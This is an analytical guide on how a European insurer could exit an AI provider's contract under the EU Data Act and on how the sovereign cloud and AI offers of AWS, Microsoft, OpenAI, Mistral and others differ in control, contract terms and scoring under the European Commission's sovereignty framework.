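The right to take data covers the customer's inputs and outputs, along with metadata. It also covers "digital assets", such as applications and configuration settings, if the customer has a right to use them that doesn't depend on the contract it is leaving. A fine-tuned model probably doesn't qualify, because the insurer's right to use it ends with the contract. The provider can also claim the weights as a trade secret. The provider doesn't have to make the insurer's tool work as well elsewhere, because only sellers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, must help customers reach equivalent functionality. Other providers must offer open interfaces free of charge and export data in a commonly used, machine-readable format.

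### Whether the insurer must still pay the €2.2 million

Lawyers disagree about whether the right to switch includes a right to end a fixed-term contract early. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act* treats it as a right to terminate even fixed-term contracts for convenience on two months' notice. Greenberg Traurig considers this unsettled, because the Act might only entitle the customer to have its data transferred. The first reading fits the text better. Article 23 requires providers to remove obstacles to terminating the contract, and Article 25 treats the contract as terminated once the switch succeeds. Neither article makes an exception for fixed terms.

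A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction allows the parties to a fixed-term contract to agree on "proportionate early termination penalties". Providers must tell customers about such penalties before they sign. The Act does not define "proportionate" or give a formula.

A provider would defend charging the full €2.2 million by arguing that the insurer accepted the commitment in return for a lower price. The provider may have reserved hardware because of that promise, and providers would stop offering discounts for commitment if customers could take them and leave early. But once the insurer has left, the provider no longer has to run the insurer's prompts and can sell the capacity to someone else, perhaps within days when demand for computing power is high. If it also charged the whole remaining sum, it would be better off than if the insurer had stayed.

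A fairer penalty would be repayment of the discount. If the insurer had received 20% off, the service it bought for €1.4 million would have cost €1.75 million at the published price, so the penalty would be €350,000. The provider could add the documented cost of any capacity it could not resell. No court seems to have endorsed this formula, but the insurer can propose it for the order form so that the parties can calculate the penalty instead of arguing about whether it is proportionate.

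National contract law may also help customers. Irish courts, for instance, do not enforce a sum payable on breach unless it is a genuine estimate of the loss. But a customer that uses its right to switch is not in breach, so the provider could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

US federal agencies can leave on better terms. OpenAI's agreement for government buyers makes their commitments subject to the standard procurement clause on termination for convenience. An agency that uses the clause pays for the work done and reasonable costs resulting from the termination, rather than the whole contract price.

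Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has handled complaints under the Data Act since 30 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). A German insurer could therefore complain about an obstacle to switching without first starting arbitration. A complaint would be quicker to file than an arbitration claim, but the regulator would have to decide what counts as proportionate with almost no precedent.

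### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several EU technology laws. It would exempt contracts concluded by 12 September 2025 from most of the switching rules if they are for services the provider has largely adapted to a single customer, or if the provider is a small or medium-sized company or a slightly larger "small mid-cap". Neither exemption would cover basic infrastructure, and switching charges would still end for both groups of contracts, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains.

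The insurer signed in 2026, so these exemptions would not affect it. But because of the exemptions, customers who chose a small European supplier to avoid depending on an American one might find it harder to leave than AWS customers would.

The member states' version would also put the permission for proportionate termination penalties in the Act's binding articles. Customers would then find it harder to argue that these penalties unlawfully obstruct switching, though they could still contest the amount. Greenberg Traurig notes that the amendment leaves open how a penalty relates to the fees that would have been due for the rest of the term, which is the question the insurer faces.

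Two committees of the European Parliament want to delete the exemptions, partly because providers could relabel standard products as custom-made. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wants them narrow and time-limited, because broad exceptions for old contracts create long-term lock-in. However, a small company may have set a contract's price assuming the customer would stay, and renegotiating every old agreement costs it relatively more than it costs Microsoft. A time limit would be a reasonable compromise, since most of these contracts will expire within a few years.

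The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start only once Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 22 October 2026). European industry groups did not expect that before early 2027. The ban on switching charges will therefore start on 12 January 2027 under the existing text.

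### Competition inquiries into the cloud hosts

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished investigating the cloud market on 31 July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud infrastructure and platforms, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Data-transfer fees and technical differences between clouds harmed competition by making it harder to switch or to use several clouds together. Microsoft also harmed competition by charging customers more to run software such as Windows Server on AWS or Google's cloud.

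The CMA did not find that minimum-spend discounts harmed competition. Such discounts can lower prices, and the CMA looked at the market as a whole, where large customers often negotiate with several hosts. The discounts can still harm a particular customer, such as the insurer, which has one AI provider, no spare work to shift, and a spending commitment almost 700 times the transfer fee.

The investigation did not itself change any contracts. It recommended that the CMA consider early in 2026 whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose rules of conduct on them.

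The European Commission opened three inquiries on 18 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large "gatekeeper" platforms. Two are about whether AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers for cloud services even though they do not meet the law's usual numerical thresholds. The Commission aimed to finish these within about 12 months. The third is about whether the law's existing rules suit the cloud. Simmons & Simmons reports that, for this third inquiry, the Commission arranged expert discussions for 1 July 2026 on interoperability, financial conditions and contract terms, and plans a final report by May 2027.

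These inquiries could eventually matter more to the insurer than the ban on transfer fees. Article 6(13) of the Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers to impose disproportionate conditions for ending a service, and a demand for the whole unpaid commitment could be one. But a newly designated gatekeeper has six months to comply, so even a decision in November 2026 would have taken effect after the insurer's planned exit. The designation would also bind only the cloud host, not a model developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI that sells directly.

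### Open-weight models as a way out

The insurer could also move to an open-weight model on its own hardware, which the Data Act expressly covers. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon did the same with Ergo on 1 December. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, such as Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi.

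Licences can restrict how customers use open-weight models. Mistral released Large 2 in 2024 under a licence for research and non-commercial use, and Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, so a buyer has to check the licence for the exact version it downloads. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. An internal claims tool would probably not count, but a large insurer that built the model into a policy it sells might have to show the name to its customers. Meta's terms for Llama 4 did not license the model's multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU.

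A licence is still a better basis for planning than a service contract. Once the customer has downloaded a copy, the developer can't retire it, and usually can't change its terms unless the licence reserves that right. The insurer could run the same version for five years if it accepted that newer models would be better.

A trillion parameters take up about one terabyte of memory at one byte each, or half that if the insurer compresses them further and accepts some loss of quality. The insurer would need a server with eight high-end AI chips, and a second in case the first fails. At an assumed rental price of €3 per chip per hour, the two servers cost about €420,000 a year, whether or not they are in use. Two specialist engineers at €120,000 each bring the total to €660,000, a little over half of what the insurer pays now.

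The saving depends on when the customer moves. If it leaves after 14 months and still owes the full commitment, it pays about €1.2 million for its own servers and engineers over the remaining 22 months, on top of the commitment. If it waits until the commitment expires, it avoids paying twice. While it waits, it could move the claims work gradually and spend the rest of the commitment on something easier to give up, such as help with software development.

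The cost of any loss in quality is harder to estimate. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that on Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, at ten times the cost. Ergo failed more than twice as often as Claude, and checking and correcting those failures could use up much of the saving if the work is difficult. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also ahead of Ergo on two coding tests. Summarising a claim is easier than most programming, though, and the insurer needs a model at least as good as the one it signed up for in March 2026, not the best available in 2027. Open-weight models trail the leaders by months, so one may well exist by then. A single round of tests on the insurer's 500 past claims would show whether a candidate qualifies, for about €15,000 in staff time and the rent of a server.

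A cloud host that rents out an open-weight model still controls the service, but several hosts can offer the same model. If the insurer fine-tuned the model and kept the resulting file, it could move its prompts, tests and fine-tuned model to another host unchanged and avoid spending most of the €206,000 again. It could also sign for one year instead of three, since it would no longer need a long contract to protect that work.

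## What "sovereign" AI offers promise and what their contracts allow

Once the insurer knows what leaving costs, it may want a provider that is harder for a foreign government to control. Many companies claim to sell this kind of service. Gartner expects spending on sovereign cloud services to grow by 35.6% in 2026, CIO Dive reported. In a 2025 survey by Kyndryl, which sells IT services, 65% of business leaders were changing their cloud strategies because of sovereignty rules.

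The offers fall into five types:

- a US provider's European region, with controls on where data goes (Microsoft, Google, OpenAI)
- a separate European company that a US provider owns (AWS European Sovereign Cloud)
- a locally owned operator that licenses US technology (S3NS, Bleu, Delos Cloud)
- software on the customer's premises, connected or fully disconnected (AWS AI Factories, Google Distributed Cloud, Microsoft Foundry Local)
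- a European provider or an open-weight model (Mistral with a European host)

### European regions of US providers

In a European region, the customer's data stays in Europe but the US provider still runs the service. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud adds more controls than most. Customers can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw them at any time, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026 Microsoft also began letting a European partner oversee its engineers' access, as reported in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). A buyer should ask whether the partner can refuse access or only monitor it.

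Microsoft says its customers get a consistent foundation for innovation and keep more choice over their workloads (Speirs, 2026, *Designing for sovereign AI*). Its contract makes exceptions for some features. Under Microsoft's product terms, if a customer lets a model in Foundry search with Bing, the data protection addendum no longer applies to that use, and customer data leaves the chosen geographic boundary. A claims handler who asked the tool to check a policyholder's business online could therefore send the policyholder's name abroad under weaker terms.

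Some models also fall outside data residency promises. In early 2026, Microsoft excluded Anthropic's models from its EU Data Boundary, the company's promise to keep European customers' data in the region. It switched them off by default for those customers and did not offer them in its sovereign clouds. In November 2025, Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in preview only through its global endpoint, which doesn't let customers choose where Google processes a request. OpenAI's European residency promise excludes system data, such as the insurer's schemas.

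At all three companies, data residency covers only the models and features on a list, and the newest ones may not be on it at first. The insurer should attach the list to its order form and block any model or feature that isn't on it.

These controls also leave US jurisdiction in place. Microsoft has promised to contest orders to suspend its European services and to compensate customers if it discloses data in violation of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues rightly read such promises as an admission that the company could receive such orders, since it would otherwise have no reason to promise to fight them.

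### The European company that Amazon owns

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* puts Amazon's investment in it at €7.8 billion by 2040. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises "zero operational control" from outside the EU and no critical dependencies on non-EU infrastructure.

Amazon set up four German companies to own and run the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and it owns all of them. Customers in the EU sign with another subsidiary, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL in Luxembourg. AWS calls the German parent company's advisory board independent, but three of its five members are Amazon employees, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. One of the two managing directors also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe.

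Mustafa Isik, AWS's chief technologist for sovereign cloud, divides digital sovereignty into data sovereignty and operational sovereignty in Help Net Security's sponsored article *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026). Data sovereignty covers where data sits and who can access it, and operational sovereignty covers resilience, independence and transparency. AWS's product does well by that definition, but the definition leaves out who owns the provider and whose law binds it, which worry many European buyers.

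Customers also get fewer AI models. In May 2026, AWS announced that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI would arrive in the following months. The first open-weight family, Google's Gemma 4, arrived in late September, more than eight months after the sovereign cloud opened, according to a Korean news report (최, 2026, *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*). Its largest version has 31 billion parameters, about 3% as many as Mistral's Large 4. Amazon Quick, the company's workplace assistant, was also not on the service list in September (Dina, 2026, *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop*).

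Customers using the cloud for AI have given up a good deal, although one quoted in Amazon's *Sovereignty without compromise* praises it for offering sovereignty "without giving up the innovation and scale" of AWS. But a 31-billion-parameter model may be enough to summarise claims, and the insurer would know that its prompts never left Brandenburg. The service also accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which makes it easier to switch to or from.

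### Local operators on American technology

S3NS, a French company controlled by Thales, runs Google's cloud software. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, offers Microsoft's services to Germany's public administration. All three claim that customers can use American technology through them without being subject to American control.

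The claim is strongest for disclosure orders. The customer contracts with a local company whose staff control access to the data, so an order served on Google in the US would reach a company that does not hold the files. France's SecNumCloud label, which S3NS received in December 2025, reinforces this by limiting non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. Meinhardt and colleagues think AWS's arrangement offers narrower protection, because Amazon owns the company that runs it.

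However, "shield" is too strong a word even for the local operators, because Thales, Capgemini and SAP all do business in the US and could receive legal orders there. These companies could argue more convincingly than Amazon that they do not control their subsidiaries' data.

The local operators offer less protection against cut-off orders. S3NS can check Google's updates before installing them, but it depends on Google to write them. If the US government barred Google from supplying updates, the service would gradually become less secure, and US export rules could also apply to the software already in France. A local operator can keep a promise of continuity only as long as its own licence and the law allow. The insurer should ask whether the American supplier can end the licence early.

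AI adds another layer of dependence. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", a public-sector service that would run OpenAI's models on Delos Cloud, which runs on Microsoft's technology. A German ministry would have a contract with a German company, but it would still lose access to its OpenAI model if an order like the one of June 2026 covered that model.

### AI on the customer's own premises

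On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic made Claude available inside customers' own data centres for the first time, through AWS AI Factories, which are clusters of chips and software that AWS installs for one customer or a group it chooses. Inference runs within the customer's security perimeter, and neither AWS's operators nor Anthropic can access prompts or answers, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). OpenAI's models are also becoming available this way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

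Amazon says its AI Factories keep sensitive workloads under the customer's control. That is largely true of the data, but the customer supplies only space and power, and AWS deploys and operates everything else, so AWS can still change or stop the model. If an AI Factory in Frankfurt had been running Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US order would have covered it too.

Other products are fully disconnected. Google says it built its air-gapped cloud "to remain disconnected in perpetuity" (quoted in Sukumar, 2025, *Tech's 'Sovereignty Washing' in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South*). Microsoft's Foundry Local runs AI models on the customer's hardware, and its October 2026 tools support disconnected use, according to *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026).

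Even then, the customer holds the software under a licence. In 2025, Microsoft's disconnected AI containers needed a licence file with an expiry date, so they could stop working without any signal from Microsoft. Licence terms also change without much publicity. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, found two unannounced changes to Microsoft's Azure terms in July 2026, one concerning disconnected systems and the other third-party models in Foundry. The first extended a licensing benefit, but customers would have had to read the terms to find out.

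### European providers and open-weight models

Mistral sells private and on-premises deployments to governments and industrial companies. Its annualised revenue had reached $400 million by February 2026, according to Sacra's investor research report *From Infrastructure to Intelligence Sovereignty*. Customers sign with a French company that has no American parent, but they still have to negotiate logging, suspension and price, as they would with any other provider.

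Open weights make a bigger difference than the provider's nationality. If a European host such as OVHcloud suspended the insurer, the insurer could move Large 4's weights to another host the same week.

### The five types compared

| Type of offer | Who signs, and who owns | Who can update or stop it | Whose law reaches it | AI models | What the customer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European region of a US provider | Usually an Irish subsidiary; US parent | The provider | EU law, and US law through the parent | Widest choice, but some newer models process data outside the EU | Capped damages; from Microsoft, also compensation for disclosures that violate the GDPR |
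| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Luxembourg subsidiary signs, German subsidiaries run it, Amazon owns all of them | AWS staff in the EU | EU law, US law through the parent, and US trade rules by contract | Few; first open-weight family after eight months | Capped damages, but nothing for downtime beyond service credits, barring gross negligence |
| S3NS, Bleu, Delos Cloud | The local operator signs; mostly European owners | The operator, using Google's or Microsoft's updates | Local law, and US export rules on the software | Whatever the US supplier releases to the operator | Depends on the operator's contract; the customer has no contract with the US supplier |
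| On premises, run by AWS | AWS signs and operates | AWS | As for AWS elsewhere | Claude, with OpenAI models to follow | Data stays on site, but the model stops if AWS stops it |
| On premises, disconnected | Google or Microsoft grants a licence | The customer installs updates; the provider can let the licence end | Local law, and US export rules on the software | A selection, with updates by hand | A system that keeps running, if the licence allows |
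| Mistral or an open-weight model on a European host | European companies sign; Mistral has some US investors | The host, or the customer on its own machines | EU law, and possibly US law if the host does business there | Mistral's at once; the best open-weight models trail the leaders by months | With open weights, the model itself, which it can move |

No type is best in every column. The local operators protect data better than AWS's European company does, but their customers have a longer chain of suppliers to question. A disconnected system is the hardest to switch off but takes the most work to maintain.

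### What AWS's addendum promises, and where it stops

AWS has put its sovereignty commitments into a contract, the European Sovereign Cloud Addendum. It applies automatically to every customer of the service, including an insurer with little bargaining power. AWS (2025) warrants that only staff located in the EU operate the cloud and control the systems that hold customer content. It also commits that its staff elsewhere have no technical means of reaching that content. Under its ordinary terms, AWS may access content, but only to run the service or obey the law.

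The commitments have limits that are missing from the public claims. AWS may move content out of the EU if a "valid and binding order of a governmental body" requires it, which covers any government. It makes the usual promises to redirect the authority, challenge unlawful orders and limit what it discloses. AWS also says in its FAQ that it can respond to legal requests only where it has the technical ability, so customer-held keys protect the insurer more than the promise to redirect does.

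In the continuity clause, AWS states that the cloud "is designed to operate independently and indefinitely", which describes the engineering but does not oblige AWS to keep serving anyone. If the link to the rest of the world failed, customers could retrieve their content only on the terms of the ordinary Customer Agreement. That agreement gives them 30 days after termination to do so, provided they have paid what they owe. They do not have this right if AWS terminated for cause or to comply with "requests of governmental entities".

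So after a US cut-off order, the insurer might have no contractual right to collect its 40 terabytes. AWS's data protection terms for the sovereign cloud allow 90 days to collect personal data, but they are subject to the same Customer Agreement, so which clause prevails could be disputed. The insurer's nightly copy at another company is a safer way to recover the data.

Notice periods have a similar gap. AWS gives 12 months' notice before it closes the region, unless the law requires it to act sooner. But the addendum does not change the clause that lets AWS end a single customer's agreement on 30 days' notice, which is less time than the insurer needs to rewrite its prompts.

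The trade term in the Customer Agreement would probably surprise a European buyer most. It requires both parties to comply with applicable export and sanctions rules, including those that apply to a US company. The customer also warrants that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a restricted list, including the US Treasury's. A European under US sanctions, such as the ICC judge Nicolas Guillou, who was sanctioned in 2025, could not truthfully accept these terms, even for a cloud that AWS built to be independent of the rest of its network.

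Other promises are firmer in public than in the contract:

- **Citizenship.** AWS tells the public that it is moving to a workforce made up only of EU citizens. The addendum requires staff to be EU residents or citizens, so AWS could abandon the plan without breaching it.
- **Governance.** AWS must give 12 months' notice of a material change to the German company's articles of association. It can skip the notice if the law requires the change, or if the advisory board agrees unanimously that the change does no harm. Unanimity gives the two independent members a real say over the notice, but they cannot stop the change.
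- **Subcontractors.** A customer that objects to a new subcontractor may end the agreement, stop using the affected service or move its data to another EU region, which AWS acknowledges may not be a sovereign one. The sovereign cloud had only one region when it opened.

The addendum provides no compensation if AWS breaks a sovereignty promise. Meinhardt and colleagues say both AWS and Microsoft have promised to pay compensation for disclosures that violate the GDPR and to contest orders suspending European services. The addendum contains neither promise, so a buyer that relies on them should ask AWS to write them into its order. The Customer Agreement also excludes liability for downtime and for delays caused by government orders, so the insurer would recover nothing if a US order stopped its claims tool.

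### OpenAI's licence for software on the customer's machines

A provider can end the licence for software that runs on a customer's own server. OpenAI's Service Terms cover software, code, containers and data that customers install on local machines or in a private cloud. The licence lasts for the contract term or until "written notice to Customer". OpenAI does not need a reason to give that notice, and the clause sets no minimum notice period. The customer must then permanently delete every copy.

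Customers may use this software only to work with or connect to OpenAI's services, so the clause seems meant for connectors and coding tools rather than a model that runs alone. Still, its definition includes "data, and/or other works", which could cover a model file if OpenAI delivered one. OpenAI could not delete the software from a disconnected server, but a company that kept using it would be infringing copyright, which an insurer would struggle to justify to its auditors.

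Because the Service Terms are written to prevail over the main agreement, the insurer should put any longer notice period in an order form that expressly overrides them. OpenAI may need to withdraw a dangerous component quickly, so a reasonable compromise would allow immediate withdrawal for security flaws or legal orders and require 180 days' notice otherwise.

The clause has an exception for open-source components, whose own licences prevail if they give the customer more rights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that customers keep as long as they follow its terms. A customer could therefore have firmer rights over a free OpenAI model than over the software in a paid subscription.

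### The Stanford study

In July 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published a survey of sovereign offers from five dominant US companies with wide international reach: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. They examined only each company's flagship sovereignty initiatives, using public information. They sorted the cloud hosts' products by who runs them: the host with added software controls, a local partner, or cleared local staff on a disconnected system. They also reviewed smaller companies that use the language of sovereignty, without trying to be comprehensive.

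A count up to June 2026 lists 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made AI data centres that local telecoms companies often run. It also lists 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme of partnerships with governments. About half involved the company's Stargate data-centre project, and six were only about education.

They found real gains in control. Most of the initiatives offer practical ways to keep government records and citizens' data in the country, and many give local developers their first access to advanced chips. But they also concluded that the offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the sellers. A country that builds on Nvidia's hardware and software would have to rewrite much of its code to move to AMD or Intel. OpenAI's partners get local access to its models but cannot inspect or modify the underlying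 systems.

Switching between these sellers would not solve the problem either, because their strongest rivals are also American. Some of them also sell together. Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, jointly promise customers control, choice, flexibility and resilience (Ongena, 2026, *Sovereign AI*).

The study's best example of the remaining risk is Stargate UK, which Britain had treated as part of its plans for sovereign AI. OpenAI decided to shelve the project without any foreign government intervening. A company that counts on an announced data centre faces the same risk unless its contract gives it a remedy for delay.

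The study is more useful for comparing who operates a service than for predicting what a customer could recover, which public descriptions rarely cover. It is also mainly about governments. A ministry planning a national AI programme may be tied to its supplier for decades, while the insurer can limit its exposure with a one-year contract and a tested second model. Still, the study's advice suits both. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend options, such as open-source AI, that widen a buyer's choices without cutting it off from the best models.

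### Whether the offers are "sovereignty washing"

Critics accuse the US cloud hosts of sovereignty washing, or selling cosmetic changes as control. Sukumar cites the scholars Rebecca Adler-Nissen and Kristin Eggeling, who found that cloud companies' use of the label was "empty in substance and impossible to implement". The critics mainly argue that American companies remain subject to US disclosure laws whatever their service agreements promise.

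Sukumar strengthens the charge with some history. The first sovereign clouds, from 2020, responded to European worries about privacy, and he accepts that many of their features were genuine attempts to help customers comply with the GDPR. Since 2025, Europeans have worried more that American companies will cut off their access. Sellers have responded with renewed sovereign products, although controls on where data is stored do little to prevent that.

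His argument about confidential computing is weaker. He takes its use as a sign that some European data is still processed in the US. But confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator wherever the machine is, so a host could have good reason to use it in Frankfurt.

The controls that providers have added are real, and some have been reviewed independently. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design of Nitro, the system beneath AWS's computing services, and found that it gives AWS staff no mechanism for accessing customer content. AWS has also written the relevant controls into its service terms. A policyholder's medical report is safer on such a system than on a badly maintained server with a European owner.

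An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that sovereignty rules cost more than they are worth, because sovereign clouds raise costs and slow innovation while adding visibility and political control but no technical security. It cites an estimate that discriminatory rules in a draft European security certificate would cause annual losses of between €29 billion and €610 billion. The top of that range is 21 times the bottom, so the estimate shows little more than the direction of the effect. It also concerns rules that would exclude foreign companies, and an insurer can buy a sovereign service without supporting such rules.

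The providers' best argument to AI customers is that American companies make the strongest models, though how much model quality matters depends on the task.

The charge of sovereignty washing is therefore fair when a company uses "sovereign" to suggest protection from foreign law or from a cut-off and its contract offers neither, but unfair when the seller claims only data residency and restricted access and delivers them. Microsoft's and AWS's products deliver much of that, and their contracts state the limits. The main problem is the advertising, which uses the same word for all of these protections.

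The debate also mixes sovereignty with reliability. In November 2026, Outlook and Teams failed while EU leaders were meeting in Dublin to discuss AI. *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mistral, President Macron of France and lawmakers responded by renewing their calls to rely less on American technology. An outage is a good reason to have a second supplier, but it gives little reason to prefer a European one, because European providers fail too. In March 2021, a fire destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg, and some customers permanently lost data they had not backed up elsewhere.

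### What the European options still depend on

European providers have fewer American dependencies, but still have some. Meinhardt and colleagues found that few of the smaller companies selling sovereignty use the word to mean fully domestic, and that most build on foreign foundations. For Mistral and its hosts, the main dependencies are chips, software and capital.

Mistral announced in June 2025 that its own data centre south of Paris would start with 18,000 Nvidia chips. European hosts that rent out AI servers also mostly use Nvidia's chips, along with CUDA, the software that programs them. US export controls can delay new supplies, as they did when Kazakhstan bought its first supercomputer, but they cannot easily disable chips that a customer already has. A ban would first affect replacements and expansion, so a customer with working servers could have years to adapt, unlike a customer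 renting Claude in June 2026, who had no time.

Mistral also used American clouds for part of its own service in 2025, when its published list of subcontractors included Microsoft and Google. A customer that chose Mistral's API to avoid US hosts could still have been using one. Such a customer should check the current list and ask for the right to refuse American subcontractors, or run the model weights itself.

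Mistral's investors include Nvidia, Microsoft and the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but the largest outside shareholder after its 2025 funding round was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. A minority shareholder normally cannot order a company to hand over its customers' data, so a future buyer matters more than the present investors. If an American group bought Mistral, a customer's provider could become US-owned in the middle of its contract. The insurer should ask for the right to leave without paying the rest of its commitment if a company from outside the EU takes control.

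## Scoring a sovereignty claim before buying

Contracts for "sovereign" cloud services differ on so many points that a buyer comparing two of them needs a consistent way to weigh the differences. In October 2025, the European Commission published a scoring framework for a tender to supply cloud services to the EU's institutions. The Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) encourages private organisations to use it too. The insurer can adapt the framework, but should first work out what the final score leaves out.

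### Eight objectives and five levels

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives each a fixed weight.

| Objective | Weight | What evaluators look at |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Who has final authority, protection against a takeover, EU financing and jobs, ability to keep running if told to stop |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Which law governs the provider, and how foreign authorities could compel access |
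| Data and AI | 10% | Who controls the encryption keys, records of access, place of processing, EU control over AI models |
| Operational | 15% | Ease of moving elsewhere, and whether EU staff can run the service without a foreign supplier |
| Supply chain | 20% | Origin of hardware and software, visibility of suppliers |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards and licences, documentation, EU independence in high-performance computing |
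| Security and compliance | 10% | Certifications, EU-based security teams, independent patching and audits |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy efficiency, reuse of hardware, reporting of emissions |

Evaluators use each bidder's answers to work out a score and a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) for each objective. The table gives the general meaning of each level and the European Commission's later guidance on what it takes to reach that level on legal exposure.

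| Level | General meaning | Requirement on legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Non-EU parties control everything under non-EU law | None |
| SEAL-1 | EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and non-EU parties keep exclusive control | None given |
| SEAL-2 | EU law is enforceable, and non-EU parties have indirect control | Separate legal entities, limited exposure to export controls |
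| SEAL-3 | Non-EU parties have only marginal control | Non-EU law does not apply, and export controls cannot reach member states |
| SEAL-4 | Complete EU control with no critical foreign dependency | Operations designed and run only in the EU, with international institutions also protected from export controls |

The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bidder that falls below one of these minimums. A service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective.

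The evaluator then ranks the remaining bidders by score, which also counts towards the tender's quality mark. For each objective, the evaluator divides the points a bidder earned by the maximum available and multiplies the result by the objective's weight. The sum of the eight results is the bidder's score out of 100.

The Commission says it gave legal exposure a weight of only 10% because the tender already contained significant safeguards on legal and security matters. A private buyer without those safeguards has no reason to copy that weight. Supply chain has the largest weight, but bidders may score similarly on it if they all depend on the same American chips.

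### Two invented offers

Suppose the insurer compares a US provider's European region with a small European host, giving each up to ten points per objective. The US provider's region has detailed documentation and strong security, and the customer holds the encryption keys, but the parent company must obey US orders. The small host has European owners, but it has few certificates, thin documentation and tools that work only on its own systems.

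| Objective | American region | Level | Small host | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 4/10 × 15 = 6.0 | SEAL-1 | 8/10 × 15 = 12.0 | SEAL-3 |
| Legal | 1/10 × 10 = 1.0 | SEAL-1 | 9/10 × 10 = 9.0 | SEAL-3 |
| Data and AI | 7/10 × 10 = 7.0 | SEAL-2 | 6/10 × 10 = 6.0 | SEAL-2 |
| Operational | 7/10 × 15 = 10.5 | SEAL-2 | 5/10 × 15 = 7.5 | SEAL-2 |
| Supply chain | 5/10 × 20 = 10.0 | SEAL-2 | 4/10 × 20 = 8.0 | SEAL-2 |
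| Technology | 6/10 × 15 = 9.0 | SEAL-2 | 4/10 × 15 = 6.0 | SEAL-2 |
| Security | 8/10 × 10 = 8.0 | SEAL-3 | 4/10 × 10 = 4.0 | SEAL-2 |
| Environmental | 9/10 × 5 = 4.5 | SEAL-2 | 3/10 × 5 = 1.5 | SEAL-2 |
| **Total** | **56.0** | **SEAL-1** | **54.0** | **SEAL-2** |

The American region wins by two points despite scoring only one point out of ten on legal exposure. With no points there, it would still have won by 55 to 54. Any weighted average lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another, even though good environmental reporting does not stop a US warrant.

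A minimum level for each objective prevents this. If the insurer required SEAL-2 throughout, as the Commission did in its tender, it would reject the American region before comparing scores, because the region has no separate European entity able to run the service. The small host would pass narrowly. If it could not let customers audit its critical suppliers, it would miss SEAL-2 on supply chain, and the insurer would have no eligible offer left.

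The ranking also depends heavily on the weights.

| Change to the weights | American region | Small host |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Three points from supply chain to legal | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| Five points from supply chain to legal | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Five points from supply chain to security | 57.5 | 54.0 |
| All five environmental points to legal | 52.0 | 57.0 |

Moving three points of weight is enough to change the winner, so anyone who sets the weights after reading the offers can choose the result. Small differences of opinion between evaluators also matter. If the small host scored one more point out of ten on supply chain, there would be a tie. The minimum levels don't depend on the weights, so they are harder to manipulate, provided the buyer fixes them in advance.

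### The Commission's own tender

The Commission first used the framework to buy up to €180 million of cloud services over six years. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) names the four winners:

- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with OVHcloud and CleverCloud, reached SEAL-3.
- STACKIT, which belongs to the German retail group Schwarz, reached SEAL-3.
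- Scaleway, which belongs to the French group Iliad, reached SEAL-3.
- Proximus of Belgium, with S3NS, Clarence and Mistral, reached SEAL-2.

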